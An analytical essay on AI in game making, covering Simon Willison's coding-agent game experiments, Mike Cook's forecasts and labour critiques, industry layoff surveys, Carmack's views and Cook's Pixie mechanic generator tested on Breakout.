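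Seven months later Willison declared that October 2026 was an inflection point for "vibe coding" games, or describing a game and letting an AI write the code. *Battle Drones* was the first of his experiments that he found fun, and he was a little embarrassed that he had made it fun by telling Claude to "Make it a LOT more fun". Cook had said in 2025 that Muse was a long way from AI designing games on its own. The raccoon games show that coding agents had come much closer to doing so by August 2026. The museum game took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at list prices. The agent reviewed its own screenshots but missed a giant black eyeball floating over each raccoon's head, which it corrected after two short messages from Willison.

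These results are compatible with Lantz's theory. *Battle Drones* is a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*, with the kind of fixed rules he admires. AI made it, but playing it doesn't consist of talking to an AI. The agents also succeeded with the approach Cook had preferred to Muse's, which is to produce a real program that keeps track of its own world. But Willison's evidence is limited to small games that he judged himself, so it is little help in judging whether an agent could make a long role-playing game worth finishing.

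### The forecast of 2024

In the first Rock Paper Shotgun article, Cook used the history of procedural generation to support his forecast that offline, invisible and light systems would last. In 2005 Will Wright, the designer of *Spore*, told developers that procedural generation could meet the growing demand for high-quality content. Most companies instead hired more people and worked them harder. The technique that spread most widely was SpeedTree, a tool for making trees and plants, which environment artists have used for over twenty years. According to Cook, it succeeded because it was simple, specific and reliable.

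The offline part of Cook's forecast looks right so far. Lantz assumes that AI has hugely changed how developers make games, but finds no important new games built around it. GDC's 2026 survey also found very little use of AI in features that players encounter directly. The clearest challenge to the forecast is Spawn, an online game whose players change the world by asking for things. Willison asked for a castle and a dragon, then rode the dragon around the castle. Spawn is online, visible and heavy, the opposite of what Cook forecast. But its developers spend over $3 million a month on the AI agents that build it, and it is too new to count as lasting.

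Togelius would give online systems more time. NYU's *From Turing's chess to neural game engines* reports that he expects conversational characters and neural game engines to transform games within five years. In NYU's *Why the Game Industry Is Insulated from a Potential AI Crash*, he says it would take at least ten years to work out how best to use the AI that already exists. The longer estimate seems safer given what happened to *AI Dungeon*, and nothing in the record to 2026 rules it out.

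Cook's word "invisible" has held up less well. As Cook expected, much of the use reported in GDC's survey is office work and help with code. But a coding agent that writes a whole game decides how it looks and plays, so players see its work even if they never learn that an AI did it.

The prediction about lightness has not held for coding agents, which run on heavy, general-purpose models. Nothing in the surveys or in Willison's experiments suggests that small hand-gathered collections are replacing those models. There were signs of this in 2024. *AI Dungeon* and the other viral GPT-2 demo, which wrote simple programs, used the same heavy model. *AI Dungeon* faded, but the other demo eventually led to GitHub Copilot, a lasting tool for developers.

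Generated code has an advantage over generated dialogue and pictures. Cook distrusted heavy models partly because they are hard to predict, but a developer can run a program and fix its faults before anyone plays it. Once the code works, it can run without the model, so longer play adds nothing to the AI bill. In NYU's *Game changers in video gaming*, Togelius called generative AI "a very iffy tool for level design" because one broken stage can ruin a game. An agent can avoid this problem by writing a level generator with rules like *Spelunky*'s, which a designer can inspect and test.

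Willison has already done something like this with trees. He asked Claude for a game about spotting the differences between two algorithmically generated trees, and about three hours later had one that he found "quite compelling". The program is no substitute for SpeedTree, but it is small and specialised, much as Cook predicted, even though a large model wrote it. The developer still depends on an AI company's model for further changes, and the people whose work trained the model still have the same complaint.

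## Jobs, and research that serves the people who make games

In 2021, Cook complained that fellow researchers often justify their work by promising to make game development "easier", "faster" or "cheaper", but that their papers often don't say for whom. Cook argued that people who work for a games company shouldn't expect such work to save them time. Coding agents, which came later, clearly saved time for Willison, but he was making small games for fun and could stop whenever he liked.

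### Easier for whom

Cook answered that companies buy tools to get more work out of each paid hour, not to send staff home early. Better tools change what people do, but generally not how much they do or how hard they work, unless a tool eliminates the job.

Suppose ten artists at a studio each work 40 hours a week and together make 100 props a month, and a new tool halves the time each prop takes. The studio could cut everyone's week to 20 hours on the same pay and still get 100 props. It could keep everyone on 40 hours and get 200 props. Or it could dismiss five artists and get 100 props from the other five. The tool works equally well in every case, but the artists get more free time on the same pay only if the studio shortens their week.

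Cook conceded that AI might make life easier for self-employed developers. Someone who works alone can use the saved hours to rest, though competition may push them to make a bigger game instead. According to Cook, developers released 276 games on Steam in 2010 and 9,913 in 2020.

Cook's evidence came from three widely used tools that automate part of an artist's work: SpeedTree for plants, Houdini for 3D scenery and effects, and Substance Designer for the surfaces of objects. Cook saw little sign that crunch (long periods of overtime, often unpaid, before a deadline) had eased as the tools spread. Games had become more complex and expensive, and teams had grown and come under more pressure.

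This is good evidence that better tools don't shorten the working day by themselves. But it can't show how the tools affected working hours, because games also grew larger over the same years. Without SpeedTree, artists might have modelled every tree by hand and worked even longer, or studios might have settled for fewer trees. Cook also gave no measurements of crunch from before and after the tools arrived.

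More recent figures have the same weakness. Lenovo's *GDC 2025 State of the Game Industry Report* (2025) notes that working hours were rising while more studios adopted generative AI. Cook would expect that, but studios were also laying people off, and the remaining staff may have had to cover for those who left. In the 2026 survey, 35% of contractors, consultants and solo developers worked under 30 hours a week, according to GameDev Reports' *GDC* (2026). That could fit Cook's exception for the self-employed, or many of these workers may have been short of work.

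In Rock Paper Shotgun in 2024, Cook made a similar argument about small studios, using an imaginary robot that helps to improve a game. Cook said one robot could be a huge help to independent developers struggling to compete with Ubisoft and Activision. But those companies could build a thousand robots and widen the gap again, and tens of thousands of aspiring developers couldn't afford even one. The example works less well if each extra robot helps less than the one before. A large studio spends much of its time coordinating people, so its thousandth robot may add much less than a solo developer's first.

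### Carmack's power tools

John Carmack, a co-creator of *Quake*, expects AI to let smaller teams do more. In April 2025 Microsoft released a demo in which a model generated a playable imitation of *Quake II*, and a fan complained that such technology stole jobs and disrespected developers (TechSpot, 2025). Carmack replied that software progress had made some of his own early work, such as assembling machine code by hand, as irrelevant as "chariot wheel maintenance". He thought people would eventually get a whole game from a prompt, but that dedicated teams would still make far better ones.

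Carmack's best evidence was the spread of game engines, the software developers use to build games. In a passage Taylor quotes in *(P)UGC*, he said engines had "radically expanded the range of people involved" in making games. Figures in Cook's 2021 paper support him. The website itch.io hosted over 370,000 games, many more than Steam. But 357,000 of the games on itch.io were free, so a boom in making games needn't create many paid jobs.

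In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Carmack himself called the effect on jobs "an open question". He said games could become like farming, where machines let a tiny workforce feed everyone, or like social media, where people make a living at many different scales. Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, was more confident and said opportunities should ultimately increase.

Carmack added that refusing power tools because they take people's jobs is not "a winning strategy". Cook doesn't call for that in his 2021 paper, and writes that researchers needn't abandon work just because large businesses might use it. They disagree more about whether researchers should care who gains. If game development changes as farming did, players will have plenty of cheap games and most developers will need other work. Carmack proposes nothing for those developers in his post.

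### Layoffs and missing jobs

Games companies have cut many jobs, but it is hard to say how many of the cuts were related to AI. In GDC's 2026 survey, 28% of respondents had been laid off in the previous two years. GameDev Reports adds that 48% of those laid off had not yet found another job.

AI was not among the five most common reasons for layoffs in the survey, which were restructuring, budget cuts (38%), market conditions (38%), cancelled projects (32%) and changes of strategy (31%). Respondents themselves mostly blamed poor management. According to the GameDev Reports summary, there was no obvious causal link with AI, and excess investment during the pandemic had probably mattered much more.

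These percentages are shares of respondents, who could give several reasons. Outlook Respawn (2026) wrongly treats them as shares of the jobs lost. The percentages also depend on what companies chose to tell their staff. "Restructuring" describes what a company did more than why it did it, and a studio that reorganised around AI tools could honestly use the word.

Ubisoft, one of the large companies in Cook's robot example, shows the difficulty. In November 2026 it set up a generative AI subsidiary called Motherbrain, partly to support its shrinking workforce, and confirmed that it had shed 5,200 employees in four years. Kerr (2026), in *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain*, leaves readers to decide whether the two are related. Shanklin (2026), in *Ubisoft lays off 166 more workers, opens a generative AI studio*, reports the latest cuts. Motherbrain can't have caused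 departures before it existed, but it may affect how many people Ubisoft hires in future.

Surveys of layoffs miss people whom studios never hire. Windows Central's *AI lowers the barrier to making games*, drawing on reporting by Rest of World, describes this lack of hiring in Turkey, which had over 800 studios at its peak. Graduates there used to start in junior jobs and work their way up. One developer left a huge studio to start his own and, using the coding agent Claude Code, found he needed only two employees. He has the kind of small team Carmack hoped for, but there is less work for graduates.

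One founder's story can't establish Windows Central's claim that AI is largely to blame for the shortage of junior jobs in Turkey. Students who answered GDC's survey also mentioned AI, along with competition from experienced people who had lost their jobs. That competition would make it harder for graduates to find work even if no studio used AI. If junior jobs do disappear, fewer people will get the training that later games will need, according to Cook's argument about cultural depletion.

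There is too little research to settle how far AI has caused job losses in the games industry. In *Generative AI in Game Development*, Ternar, Denisova and colleagues (2025) searched for qualitative studies of how generative AI was affecting game production and found ten from 2020 to 2025 that met their criteria. Interviews can show how a tool changes someone's work, but not how many jobs it has eliminated. AI has probably left some people without an entry-level job, but nobody has shown that it caused a large share of the industry's layoffs.

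### What researchers promise

In *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) reviewed every AI paper from the 2021 IEEE Conference on Games and noted the reasons each gave for the research. Many promised to cut costs. One, on matching characters' lips to their speech, called existing methods "time-consuming and expensive".

Cook had never seen a game-AI paper that justified the claim that automation saves time or money, and repeated a developers' joke that procedural generation lets you make "twice as much content in twice as much time". Automation may still save some of either. Cook's review covered one year of one conference and didn't count how many papers made the claim, and companies may have measured savings that they never published. But researchers who promise savings should be able to cite some evidence, and a single good study would answer Cook's complaint.

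Cook had made the same promise in the first ANGELINA paper, in 2011, writing that generative systems could help "alleviate the burden on developers", and admits to having offered no evidence. As a newcomer, Cook had found it safest to copy the reasons others in the field gave. Cook simply found the problem interesting, but never mentioned this in the paper.

Cook's survey suggests this is common. They contacted 114 authors from two 2021 conferences and received 27 responses. Respondents rated personal interest highest as a motive for their work, at 4.7 out of 5, and commercialisation lowest, at 1.93. Yet none of the papers Cook reviewed mentioned the researchers' personal interest.

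Cook calls these numbers anecdotal because the sample was small. Researchers may also be reluctant to admit that money motivates them, and those already unhappy with the field's priorities may have been more likely to reply. When 25 of the researchers described their motives in their own words, five mentioned getting their work to industry, so a low score for commercialisation doesn't mean that researchers don't care about industry.

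Funding gives researchers another reason to stress economic benefits. Cook found 17 large British grants for game-AI research since 2004, and in 80% of the proposals, researchers said their work would strengthen the UK economy. Cook also disclosed that they had become more left-wing and generally opposed the dominance of large corporations in AI, and these views influenced which issues they covered. Readers therefore have reason to check what the paper leaves out, but the disclosure doesn't supply the evidence that Cook found missing.

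### What Cook wants instead

In 2021 Cook proposed that conferences require an impact statement with each paper, covering labour automation, data use and player tracking. A statement for the lip-syncing paper might have discussed whether animators would move on to more interesting work or lose their jobs. Many statements would involve guesswork, because researchers can't know how a studio will use their software, but researchers would at least have to say who they expected to benefit.

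Cook also wanted conferences to make authors disclose their computing costs, encourage them to release their code, and set aside space for research on very limited platforms such as PICO-8, an imaginary games console with deliberately tiny capacity. Cook cited an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost $12 million to train, and objected that only those with capital could profit from research on that scale. Cook argued that even as training got cheaper, the richest would always have the best systems while everyone else waited. Cheap, open tools would solve only part of the robot problem, because Ubisoft could still run a thousand robots even if a hobbyist could afford one.

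The 2021 paper also asked whom research serves outside the games industry. Cook wanted conferences to reject papers by authors working for military institutions, and counted 28 papers at two conferences over five years that had military funding or military co-authors. In 2022 Cook disclosed that the Royal Academy of Engineering, which funded Cook's fellowship, has partnerships with arms manufacturers.

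By 2024 Cook was also asking for generative models that creators could control, edit and remake for their own purposes, built without data from millions of people who had never agreed to help. Cook said it wasn't enough for people to donate their data. An illustrator with this kind of control could choose the model's training data and change the model when its pictures came out wrong, and the results would also have a clearer author. But an illustrator employed by a studio would have only as much control as the studio allowed.

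Creators might also want to avoid the technology altogether. In July 2025 Cook helped to run a week-long seminar on AI and game design at Dagstuhl, a research centre in Germany. Charity, Cook and Vas explain in *New Frontiers in AI for Game Design* that group leaders labelled their projects with traffic-light colours, an idea from the researcher Florence Smith Nicholls. Green meant the project focused on generative AI, red meant the group would avoid it entirely, and yellow meant people could use it but it wasn't necessarily the focus. Many projects were yellow. Participants could check the colour before joining a group, whereas an employee may have to use whatever tools the company adopts.

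Cook is most enthusiastic about AI that makes new kinds of play possible. His examples include *iNNk*, the drawing game in which players try to outwit an AI, and a set of research games based on *Celeste*, a very difficult platform game, in which an AI with superhuman skill helps the player. In one, the player controls only the jump button and the AI does everything else. The AI adapts to the player's jumps but doesn't play on its own, so the two have to cooperate to finish. In another, the player can ask a ghost to demonstrate a route through the level that the AI predicts the player could manage. These versions could open the game to people who can't use the full controls, and they don't threaten anyone's job, because studios don't employ people to help players through levels.

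### How Pixie works

Pixie, Cook's generator of game mechanics for Unity, puts several of these ideas into practice. In *Pixie*, Cook (2025) tested it on a copy of *Breakout*, the 1970s arcade game in which a player moves a bat to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. He was looking for ideas for power-ups, items that temporarily change the rules.

1. Cook labelled the parts of the game's code that Pixie could use, such as the ball's speed and the points for breaking a brick. Everything else was off limits.
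2. Cook marked three moments when new code should run: when the ball hit a brick, the edge of the screen or the bat.
3. Cook wrote a simple automatic player that followed the ball, and set the goal of scoring as many points as possible.
4. Pixie generated short pieces of code at random, ran the game with each one and recorded the score. It kept the best, rewrote parts of them and added new ones, then repeated the process. Cook's experiments usually ran for eight to ten rounds.

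Pixie often met the goal by awarding more points for each brick, so Cook removed the labels from the scoring code to make the search change how the game played. Another piece of code made the ball grow whenever it hit a brick. Eventually it grew so large that it touched another brick, which made it grow again, and the chain reaction cleared the board. A designer would need to limit the growth before using the idea.

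Pixie also reversed the ball's vertical speed after each hit. The game already did this once to make the ball bounce, so the second reversal cancelled the bounce and the ball carried on through the bricks until it reached the ceiling. Pixie had rediscovered a type of power-up found in most versions of *Breakout*.

Cook showed 17 developers clips of the results. They rated the two generated *Breakout* mechanics 3.94 and 3.88 out of 5 for surprise, against 1.71 and 2.65 for two designed by people. But they gave the generated mechanics only 2.12 and 2.71 for whether a game could use them as they were. In a second game, about dodging balls, they found the generated mechanics no more surprising than the human ones. Cook had chosen the clips, and the developers knew which mechanics were Pixie's and never used the program, so the survey is weak evidence of whether Pixie would help them design a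 game.

Cook could have had a language model write the code, but wanted to show what a system could do with little computing power and no training data. Pixie runs on a laptop and doesn't depend on an outside company's model. Cook also suspected that language models were too conservative for this kind of exploration, citing a 2024 study. That objection looks weaker since a coding agent came up with Willison's raccoon museum game in 2026. Coding agents also write much better code than Pixie, whose code is so messy that designers should use it for ideas and write the final version themselves.

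### Does automated game design escape the criticism?

Cook's complaint about scraped data doesn't apply to Pixie, which doesn't learn from any. His complaint about unsupported promises doesn't apply either, because he doesn't claim that Pixie saves time or money. He says that productivity was "not a concern" compared with expressiveness and playfulness.

Whom Pixie helps depends on how studios use it. As Cook argued in 2021, companies use new technology within existing power structures, whatever its inventor intended. A studio could use Pixie to try out more ideas, or to manage with one designer instead of two. Cook recognises that people may see Pixie as a threat to jobs and answers that it needs a human user to direct it, but that doesn't determine how many designers a studio will keep.

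For now the risk to designers' jobs is small. To use Pixie, a developer has to label the code, set up an automatic test and define a goal, which Cook says is difficult even for experienced AI researchers. Cook plans to make the program easier to use, which would help hobbyists but also companies that want fewer designers.

Cook's other systems vary in how well they avoid the problem. ANGELINA's stated goal of designing games without human help made it the most obvious potential replacement for a designer. *Puck* describes a "slow and personal" system for individual users and small communities. A company that wanted to cut its wage bill would have little reason to buy it. In 2022 Cook said they had sometimes been willing to work against efficiency on Puck to achieve other goals.

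In 2021 Cook asked researchers to discuss the effects on workers as carefully as they discuss their algorithms. The Pixie paper falls short of that standard, because it has several pages on how the program works and only a paragraph on jobs. Cook has never asked researchers to stop building tools that companies could use.
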